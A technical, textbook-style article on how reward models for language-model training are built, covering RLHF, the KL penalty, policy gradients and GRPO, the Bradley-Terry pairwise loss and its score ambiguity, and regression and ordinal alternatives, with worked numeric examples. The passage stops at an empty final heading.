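# Training objectives for reward models: supervised losses and reinforcement learning

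## What a reward model is and what it learns from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's output roughly as a person would. It is mainly used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This training requires a signal that separates good answers from bad ones, for far more answers than people could grade. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to reproduce them, and use it to grade the remaining answers. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses, and training shifts that distribution towards responses with high scores.

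There are two main kinds of reward model. A *scalar reward model* takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number. A *judge* outputs a *verdict* as text, stating which of two responses is better or what score a response gets. Many judges first generate reasoning, called a *reasoning trace*. Both kinds can learn from the same human labels, but developers can choose among training objectives, and the objective determines what the number or verdict means.

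### Why learn a reward

Reinforcement learning is easiest when someone can write down the reward, such as points in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough formula will often reward behaviour that people wouldn't want. People can recognise a good result, but having them grade every attempt would be impractical because the system may need thousands of hours of practice. Instead, the reward was learned from contractors' comparisons of pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison and saw less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

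One reason to train a reward model on comparisons rather than marks out of ten is that people find it hard to score consistently. Two raters may give the same answer different scores, and one rater's scoring may drift over an afternoon, but choosing the better of two answers needs no shared scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks.

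For some language tasks a formula does exist, but it matches human judgement poorly. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the overlap in wording with a reference summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE's rankings with those of human labellers. They agreed about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models, and about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on the better summaries from models trained with human feedback. The paper's learned reward models agreed with the labellers on 62% of comparisons between those better summaries.

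### From comparisons to a trained policy

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps after an initial round of fine-tuning on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a general assistant.

1. Collect comparisons. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking breaks up into *preference pairs*: a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one a person preferred. Nine ranked responses give 36 pairs.
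2. Fit the reward model. The team took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into word probabilities, and had it output one number instead. Training then pushed the number for the preferred response above the number for the other.
3. Train the policy. The policy wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

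Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

A reward model fitted this way learns what the raters chose, including their shortcuts. The summarisers trained by Ziegler and colleagues became "smart copiers" that copied whole sentences from the source text. Labellers liked the results, possibly because copied text is quick to check for accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues described their target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values in general. Some recent preference data involves no people. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a language model for Indian languages, used two models to write the candidate responses and a third to pick the winner. The developers had not checked the resulting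 judge against the preferences of Indian speakers.

### The penalty for drifting

Maximising the reward model's score without restraint goes wrong. The reward model has seen only a narrow range of text, and a policy that moves outside that range can find responses that score well for no good reason. The standard remedy subtracts a penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

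Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, for a response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, and zero for a response whose probability has not changed. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, hence the name *KL penalty*. The penalty keeps the policy near text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful, and it also discourages the policy from producing only one type of answer.

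Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of weakening the penalty by training a series of policies against one reward model, each with a different $\beta$, and asking labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Stronger optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and under the strongest optimisation the reward model's predictions ran opposite to what people preferred. Fresh comparisons also help. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during policy training, using comparisons of samples from the current policy.

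The penalty has become less common. Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that many developers switch it off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers. That makes some sense, since a rule that checks a sum still works when the text looks unfamiliar, while a learned reward model might not.

### Losses and rewards

The pipeline uses *supervised learning* in step 2 above and *reinforcement learning* in step 3. In supervised learning, the developer supplies the correct output, or a label, for each example. A loss measures how far the model's prediction is from that label, and training lowers the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own output without being given a correct one, receives a reward for it, and becomes more or less likely to produce it again.

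The basic tool for step 3 is the *policy gradient*. The aim is to raise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)]$, which is the sum over all possible outputs of $\pi(y)R(y)$. Nobody can compute that sum for text, because there are too many possible responses. But since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is itself an average over the policy's own samples:

$$\nabla \, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \right]$$

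The algorithm samples some outputs from the model, finds the change in the model's parameters that would make each output more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to its reward.

The basic policy-gradient update is noisy. Suppose two responses earn rewards of 7 and 8. Because both rewards are positive, sampling either response raises its probability, and the better one pulls ahead only slowly, over many samples. Subtracting a *baseline* of 7.5 from each reward makes the update lower the probability of the weaker response and raise that of the stronger one. This does not bias the gradient. For any constant $b$, the expected value of $b \, \nabla \log \pi$ is $b$ times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. The reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*.

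Algorithms differ largely in where they get the baseline. PPO, the method behind InstructGPT, trains a further large network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper option, *group relative policy optimization* or GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same input and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

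If four outputs receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 0.58 and the failure has an advantage of −1.73. Every token in an output gets the same advantage. When all the outputs in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the update. GRPO also clips each update to limit how far a single batch can move the model, and in its original form it adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

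As Lambert discusses, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to inputs on which the outputs nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. In a group of 64 outputs with a single failure, that failure has an advantage of about −7.9, compared with −1 for each failure in an evenly split group. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, but the model may then learn less from hard problems that only one attempt in the group solves.

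*DeepSeekMath* explains that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both update a model using a weighted average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over some outputs. Supervised fine-tuning takes the outputs from a fixed dataset and gives them all weight 1. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, samples them from the model itself and weights them by advantage, which can be negative. Experiments on a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model tested these differences separately. Sampling from the current model rather than its frozen starting point made little difference early on but clearly helped later, once the two had diverged. Weighting by advantage, instead of crediting all correct answers equally and not penalizing wrong ones, improved results further.

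A *contextual bandit* is a one-step decision problem in which an agent sees a context, chooses an action, and receives a reward for that action only. Policy training fits this description if the whole response counts as a single action, which is how *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes RLHF. The policy receives a score only for the response it generated, not for other possible responses.

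### Two uses of reinforcement learning

The rewards discussed so far are for the policy. Since 2025, a number of groups have also used reinforcement learning to train the reward model itself. The two uses are easy to confuse because they share the same algorithms and papers on them can have nearly the same title.

| | Training the policy | Training a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A user's prompt | A prompt and one or more responses to it |
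| Sampled output | A response | A reasoning trace and a verdict |
| Source of the reward | The reward model | Agreement between the verdict and a recorded label |

The reward for training a judge can be simple. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), it is 1 if the judge's verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also used reinforcement learning to train a judge, then used the judge's feedback to train policies.

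Developers usually train a scalar reward model on labels with a supervised loss. In RLHF, reinforcement learning begins only when they train the policy to increase the reward model's scores. They can train a judge either by fitting it to recorded preferences with a supervised loss or by reinforcement learning, where they sample verdicts from it and reward the ones that agree with those preferences.

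The statistics behind reward models date to 1952, when Bradley and Terry published a model of paired comparisons in which each item has a hidden strength and the difference in strength sets the odds of winning. Chess ratings use a similar idea. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model in 2017 to learn rewards for Atari games and simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues made it work well for summaries in 2020, and InstructGPT extended it to general instructions in 2022. In 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* offered a way to skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning followed in 2025, with *JudgeLRM* in April and *RM-R1* and *J1* in May.

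### Seventy raters out of a hundred

A small example helps in comparing the objectives. Suppose 100 raters see two answers to the same prompt, and 70 prefer answer A while 30 prefer answer B. Raters can disagree like this without anyone making a mistake. Perhaps A is brief and B is thorough, and more raters wanted brevity.

A 70–30 split is ordinary, though the pair is harder than average. Two raters drawn at random from this hundred would agree about 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). The labellers in Ouyang et al. agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would mean a split of about 84–16 if every pair were equally contested. Real datasets mix pairs on which nearly everyone agrees with pairs that divide raters almost evenly, so some will split about 70–30.

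Disagreement among raters also limits how accurate any reward model can be. On this pair, even a model that captured the raters' preferences perfectly could predict an individual rater's choice only 70% of the time. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% accuracy on the labellers who had supplied their training data and 69.6% on labellers they had never seen. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers agreed with one another.

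In practice, nobody asks a hundred people about each pair. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to more than one labeller. If only one person labels this pair, there is a 30% chance that the dataset records B as the better answer. Whichever answer it records, the dataset doesn't show that labellers would disagree about the pair.

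## The pairwise classification loss and the score it defines

The standard way to train a scalar reward model is to treat each preference pair as a classification problem, where the task is to predict which of two responses the rater chose. The reward model gives each response a score, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the scores into the probability that the rater chose the first. What the scores mean therefore depends on what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about raters.

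### From noisy opinions to a probability

Suppose that responses A and B to a prompt have fixed qualities $r_A$ and $r_B$, and that a rater perceives each quality with some error:

$$u_A = r_A + \varepsilon_A, \qquad u_B = r_B + \varepsilon_B$$

The rater picks A if $u_A > u_B$, that is, if $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < r_A - r_B$. The errors cover everything that makes one choice differ from another, such as careless reading or one rater's unusual preference for short answers.

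Getting a probability out of this requires a distribution for $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$. The Bradley-Terry model corresponds to the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The chance that a logistic variable falls below $z$ is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, known as the sigmoid function, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r_A - r_B$$

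The difference in scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers A. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, and 3 means 95%. Bradley and Terry originally gave each item a positive strength $p$ and set the probability to $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, so strengths of 7 and 3 give 70%. Lambert shows that substituting $p = e^r$ turns this into the score-difference form.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats every reward as a random variable and derives Bradley-Terry as a special case under particular distributional assumptions. Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise, but normal noise would give almost the same curve. Its stronger assumption is that one number per response is enough. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model implies that 84% prefer A to C. Real groups may not fit this pattern, and their preferences can even be cyclic, with one majority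 preferring A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends reading the model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

### The loss

Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. The probability of a whole dataset is a product over pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into something to minimise. Each pair then contributes the log loss

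$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Training with the pairwise loss is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the connection in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. If the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, $r = w \cdot h$, then the score gap is $w \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$. Fitting $w$ is then an ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences.

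Take the pair from the end of the previous section, where 70 of 100 raters preferred A. Write $d = r_A - r_B$. The average loss over the hundred labels is

$$-0.7 \log \sigma(d) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-d)$$

The derivative of the average loss is $\sigma(d) - 0.7$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, which gives $d = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. The loss there is 0.61. It can't reach zero because the raters disagree, and it isn't far below the 0.69 that a model would get by giving both answers the same score. An overconfident model with a gap of 3 would have an average loss of 0.95, which is worse than if it had scored the answers equally.

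### Easy, close and misordered pairs

The gradient shows how much each pair moves the model:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\left(1 - \sigma(d)\right) \nabla (r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $d$ is now the chosen score minus the rejected one. A training step raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability the model had given to the wrong answer.

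| Pair | Score gap $d$ | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Weight of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correctly ordered | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Close | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Badly misordered | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has almost no further effect. Misordered pairs have the largest effect, but their weight never exceeds 1, which limits the damage from any single wrong label. In the 70–30 example, the updates cancel at a gap of 0.85, where the 70 labels that push the gap up have weight 0.3 each and the 30 that push it down have weight 0.7 each, for a total of 21 in each direction.

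The weight is only one factor in the gradient. The other, $\nabla (r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, depends on how differently the model represents the two responses. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) showed that, for the model's last layer, the size of this factor equals the distance between the two responses' internal representations. If a correct program and a copy with one bug have nearly identical representations, the pair produces a small update even when the model scores the buggy copy higher, whereas a refusal paired with a harmful answer produces a large update. On RewardBench, a standard collection of test pairs for reward models, the reasoning pairs were closest together and had the smallest gradients.

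Xie and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each pair's loss by the distance, relative to a running average. With two small base models and two datasets, average RewardBench accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8. Accuracy in some other categories fell by a point or two. The correction changes which pairs the model learns most from in a limited amount of training. It doesn't change which gap is best for a pair with many labels, because multiplying a pair's loss by a positive number doesn't move its minimum.

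### One label per pair

The gap of 0.85 required a hundred labels for the same pair, but most pairs have only one. If that label is A, the loss on the pair alone is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, which keeps falling as $d$ grows and never reaches a minimum. A model flexible enough to fit the pair independently of the others will keep widening the gap without limit, though more and more slowly. If the one rater was among the 30 who preferred B, the gap will go towards minus infinity instead.

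Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give a small example of the harm this does in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, its best-fitting score is infinitely far above the first option's, and a policy trained on those scores will choose the third option, whose true reward is 0. With enough comparisons of every pair, the fitted scores converge to the true ones, so the problem comes from using this loss on pairs with few comparisons.

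In practice, single labels can still yield sensible probabilities, provided that the reward model generalises across pairs and doesn't memorise them. The model shares its parameters across all prompts, so it can't treat every pair in isolation, at least at first. For example, a dataset might contain thousands of different pairs of a brief answer and a thorough one, with one label per pair, in which the brief answer wins 70% of the time. A model that has learned only this general pattern will minimise the loss by scoring the brief answer about 0.85 higher in every pair.

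Developers usually train for one *epoch*, a single pass over the data, because the model can memorise pairs it sees again. Lambert calls this the most common practice. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried longer schedules and found that one epoch worked best.

Responses can also repeat within one epoch. Ouyang and colleagues had up to nine ranked responses per prompt, so each response appeared in up to eight pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaging their losses, which also saved computation because the model processed each response only once.

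Another remedy is to soften the labels. Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with a value such as 0.9, which limits the optimal score gap to $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ however long training lasts. It treats every pair alike, and it lowered accuracy with both base models in tests by Xie and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues use a more selective method that moves the labels towards the model's current predictions after each epoch. The model learns the true proportion for a pair with many labels before those labels have moved much. But its prediction for a pair with a single label is still close to the initial 50%, so that label moves towards a tie and loses its influence.

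### A language model with one output

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one, called its hidden state. In place of the layer that turns the hidden state into word probabilities, a scalar reward model has a *linear head*, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results:

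$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

The head usually reads the hidden state at the last token of the response. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and response. The head has few parameters. Liu, Shi and Sun list the hidden state of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at 4,096 numbers, so its head would have 4,096 weights and the constant $b$. Training adjusts the rest of the language model along with the head.

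The model scores each response separately, and only the loss compares the two scores. After training, developers can therefore score a single response, or rank fifty of them by running the model fifty times rather than once for each of the 1,225 possible pairs. However, the model can't compare the responses directly, for example by checking where two solutions diverge.

### What the number means

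Adding 10 to the score of both responses in a pair changes neither the gap nor the loss. The same is true if the amount added depends on the prompt. For any function $C(x)$ of the prompt alone, the scores

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

fit any set of preference pairs exactly as well as $r$ does. The constant $b$ in the linear head is a simple case: it cancels in every pair, so the labels never affect it.

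The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is the model's estimate of the log-odds that a rater, drawn from the population who labelled the data, would prefer the first. A single score has no meaning on its own, and neither does a comparison of scores across prompts. If one response scores 4 on a question about tax law and another scores 1 on a request for a poem, it doesn't follow that the first is better or that raters would be happier with it. As Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, a suitable choice of $C(x)$ could reverse the order of those two scores without changing any predicted preference. The labels contain no information about $C(x)$, so its value in a trained network comes from the starting point of training and the way parameters are shared.

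The loss determines the scale of the scores but not their level. Doubling every score would turn a predicted probability of 70% into 84%, which would change the loss.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to deal with the constant in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models into an ensemble, hoping that the models would make different mistakes. A cautious way to combine them is to take the lowest score any model gives a response. But if one model's scores are 10 points below the others' on some prompt, the lowest score will always be that model's, and the other models' scores will have no effect. The problem doesn't arise for reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a summary is factually accurate.

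### Which policy-training methods the constant affects

In principle, the constant shouldn't matter for training a policy. The policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Adding $C(x)$ to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. The constant can still affect the path training takes toward that policy, and real training runs stop well before reaching it.

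PPO is affected because its value function, the network that predicts its baseline, has to learn $C(x)$ as well. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 10.85 and 10. If the value function starts out predicting 0, both responses seem far better than expected, and the update pushes up the probability of both almost equally strongly. Once the prediction reaches about 10.4, the advantages become +0.4 and −0.4, which is what the preference data supports. If the same responses had scored 0.85 and 0, the value function would have had almost nothing to learn. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO, starting from the same value function, can make different updates for two reward models that encode identical preferences. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways. They shifted all scores so that human-written answers averaged zero, which fixes one overall constant but not the differences between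 prompts. They also initialised the value function from the reward model, which probably helped it predict those differences from the start.

GRPO isn't affected by $C(x)$, because it subtracts the group average, which includes $C(x)$, from each score. For a group of two, scores of 10.85 and 10 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do scores of 0.85 and 0. Scores of 8.5 and 0 would too, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. That division discards the overall size of the gaps between scores, which is the only thing about the scale that the Bradley-Terry loss determines, and keeps their relative spacing within the group.

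The constant also doesn't affect methods that use only score differences. These include direct preference optimization and *best-of-n* sampling, which generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Another is P3O, proposed by Wu and colleagues, which samples two responses per prompt and updates the policy in proportion to the difference between their scores. In a test on conversations with an assistant, GPT-4 chose P3O's responses over PPO's 57% of the time. P3O also differs from PPO in treating the whole response as one action, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the constant.

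For the same reason, combining the score with other rewards takes care. In one stage of training, Wang and colleagues wanted to add the reward model's score to a check, worth 0 or 1, of whether a response obeyed explicit instructions such as a word limit. They first standardised the scores within each group of responses and passed the result through a sigmoid, which put it between 0 and 1. Because the scores have no lower limit, they also couldn't use a fixed low reward to penalise responses that switched from English to another language, so they gave those responses the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

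### Centring

Some developers remove the ambiguity during training by adding a penalty on the sum of the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + \lambda\,(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2$$

The penalty is zero when the two scores are equally far above and below zero, so it fixes $C(x)$ without restricting the gap. The 70–30 pair would get scores of +0.42 and −0.42. Eisenstein and colleagues used this penalty to make their ensembles workable. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses it for a 4-billion-parameter reward model that grades mathematical reasoning, and reports that the penalty separates the scores of good and bad solutions more cleanly.

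With centring, a score of zero means only that a response is about as good as the typical response to that prompt in the training data. If both responses in a pair are terrible, their scores will still be centred on zero. Centring has no obvious benefit for methods that only compare responses to the same prompt. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default recipe.

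### Margins, ties and rankings

A chosen-or-rejected label omits how much better the chosen response was. When raters supply that information, one way to use it is a margin. The developers of Meta's Llama 2 trained its reward model with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

where $m$ is larger for pairs with a stronger preference. If the chosen response had a rating of 5 and the rejected one a rating of 2, $m$ might be 3, and the model would have to separate them by more than 3 points before the loss became small. According to Lambert, the Llama team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it brought diminishing improvements. Xie and colleagues found no consistent gain from two versions of it. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) adapts the margin to each pair, on the grounds that in role-play dialogue the gap between the better and worse response varies a great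 deal.

Margins also change what the score means. With a constant margin of 1, the gap that minimizes the loss for the 70–30 pair is about 1.43 instead of 0.85. Interpreting that gap as log-odds would imply that 81% of raters preferred A, rather than 70%.

Soft labels keep the probabilistic meaning. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, let the label $z$ take values between 0 and 1:

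$$\mathcal{L} = -z \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-z) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

A tie is $z = 0.5$, and the loss is then lowest when the scores are equal. "Slightly better" might be $z = 0.75, for which the loss is lowest when the scores differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Developers often discard this information. The Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, merged the top two and dropped the rest. Xiong, Dong and Yang deleted pairs with equal scores in an open recipe from 2024. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, finer labels gave more accurate reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and including a certain share of ties helped even when the total number of pairs was held fixed.

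Their theory attributes the gain to less noise, since a label of 0.7 gives the average of many yes-or-no labels without their random variation. The theory assumes that the labels are right on average, so that "slightly better" corresponds to pairs on which 75% of people agree. Liu and colleagues suggest putting that definition in the instructions for raters. Without it, the assumption is doubtful, because a rater can feel strongly about a pair on which people are evenly split.

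For rankings of more than two responses, the natural extension is the *Plackett-Luce model*. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on, and at each step the chance of picking a response is its strength $e^r$ divided by the total strength of the responses still available. If A, B and C have strengths of 7, 3 and 2, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

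$$\frac{7}{7+3+2} \times \frac{3}{3+2} = 0.35$$

With two responses, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, and the constant $C(x)$ is still undetermined. The Starling chat models used a reward model trained this way.

### Use in current systems

Developers have tried many replacements for the basic loss. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which presents a series of open reward models, tested several, including focal loss, which concentrates on hard pairs, and hinge loss, which ignores pairs once their scores are far enough apart, but adopted the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Other losses can also produce useful reward models, but Bradley-Terry remains a common default.

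The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade*, from December 2025, closely follows the description above. Wang and colleagues added a linear head to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss for one epoch on 82,000 preference pairs, after removing ties from one of the source datasets. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the size of the base model, from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters to 95.2% at the largest size, and the smaller models' scores depended more on a response's style than on its quality. They then used the reward model's scores to train policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO and no KL penalty.

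Scores rose by 18 to 20 percentage points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, but fell by 12 to 21 points on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit constraints. The team attributes part of the drop to the reward model, which favoured qualities that people like even when those qualities conflicted with the constraints. Later training with the rule-based check more than reversed this drop.

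*Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) reweights the training data but keeps the Bradley-Terry loss. It starts from the premise that a reward model trained on the Skywork preference pairs picks up surface cues because those cues predict which response the rater chose. The method estimates how giving each training pair more weight would affect the model's errors on a separate test of such biases. It then assigns every pair a weight and retrains the model.

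## Supervised losses on ratings, correctness labels and written verdicts

The pairwise loss determines only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Developers who want to interpret a score on its own need a label for each response, such as a rating out of five or a record of whether the final answer is correct. They can also skip the score and train a language model to state in writing which response is better. Each option has its own loss, and its output estimates a different quantity.

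### The expected rating

A regression reward model has the same linear head as a Bradley-Terry model, but training minimises the squared error between its output and a recorded rating $s$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2$$

If many raters rate the same response, the average loss is lowest when the output equals their mean rating, so the output estimates the expected rating on the raters' scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on ratings from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and its predictions typically stayed within that range. Scores from their best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the same kind of data. A developer can use the regression model to discard every training example with a predicted rating below 3, but that cut-off would make no sense for the Bradley-Terry scores.

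The answer with the higher expected rating may not be the one most raters prefer. In the pair where 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A, suppose all 100 give B a 3, while 70 give A a 4 and 30 give it a 0, perhaps because it skips something they needed. The mean for A is 2.8, so a model trained by regression scores B higher by 0.2. A model trained with the pairwise loss scores A higher by 0.85. Both models fit their labels perfectly. They disagree because the pairwise loss depends on how many raters prefer each answer, while squared error also depends on how far apart the ratings are.

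### The log-odds of a correct answer

For mathematics and code, the label often records whether a response is correct. With $z = 1$ for correct and $z = 0$ for incorrect, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -z \log \sigma(r) - (1-z) \log\left(1 - \sigma(r)\right)$$

This is the log loss again, applied to one response instead of a pair. It is lowest when $\sigma(r)$ equals the proportion of positive labels, so $r$ is the log-odds that the response is correct. For any prompt, a score of 0 means an even chance of being correct and a score of 2.2 means a 90% chance.

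The difference between two such scores also has a meaning. Suppose one solution has a 90% chance of being correct and another has a 60% chance, with scores of 2.20 and 0.41. The gap of 1.79 corresponds to a probability of 86%. If the two solutions' errors are independent, that is the chance that the first solution is the correct one, given that exactly one of them is:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = 0.86$$

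Correctness labels don't rank one correct solution above another, even if one is explained far better. A dataset of preference pairs could record a preference for the better-explained solution.

### A distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The model needs no new head. It reads one response, and the developers take the probabilities that it gives to the tokens "1" to "9" as its next word and rescale them to sum to 1. Training uses ordinary preference pairs. The predicted probability that the chosen response wins is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution exceeds one drawn from the rejected response's distribution:

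$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sum_{s} p_{\text{chosen}}(s) \sum_{t < s} p_{\text{rejected}}(t)$$

On a shorter scale of 1 to 3, if the chosen response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and the rejected one has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chosen response wins with probability $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.63$. It loses with probability 0.11 and ties with probability 0.26. The loss is $-\log 0.63$, so a tie counts as a failure and training pushes the two distributions apart.

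A wide or two-peaked distribution can in principle show that raters disagree, but preference pairs alone don't determine the ratings. For the 70–30 pair, the loss is lowest when A wins 70% of the draws, B wins 30% and there are no ties. If the model always gives B a 5, it can achieve this by giving A a 9 with probability 0.7 and a 4 otherwise, or by giving A a 6 with probability 0.7 and a 1 otherwise. A's mean rating is 7.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, which is below B's 5.

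The developers anchor the scale with extra labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", which tie a response to ratings of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. On RewardBench, they grouped the ratings into these three levels and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The error was 26.7% for the base model, 10.6% after training on preference pairs, and 5.2% with the quality labels. Replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on the benchmarks tested. The advantage was smaller in a role-play test with mixed training data, where a Bradley-Terry model with a margin scored 67.9 and the ordinal model 68.1. The ordinal model reached 70.2 with quality labels, but these gave it information that the Bradley-Terry model lacked.

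### The probability of a verdict

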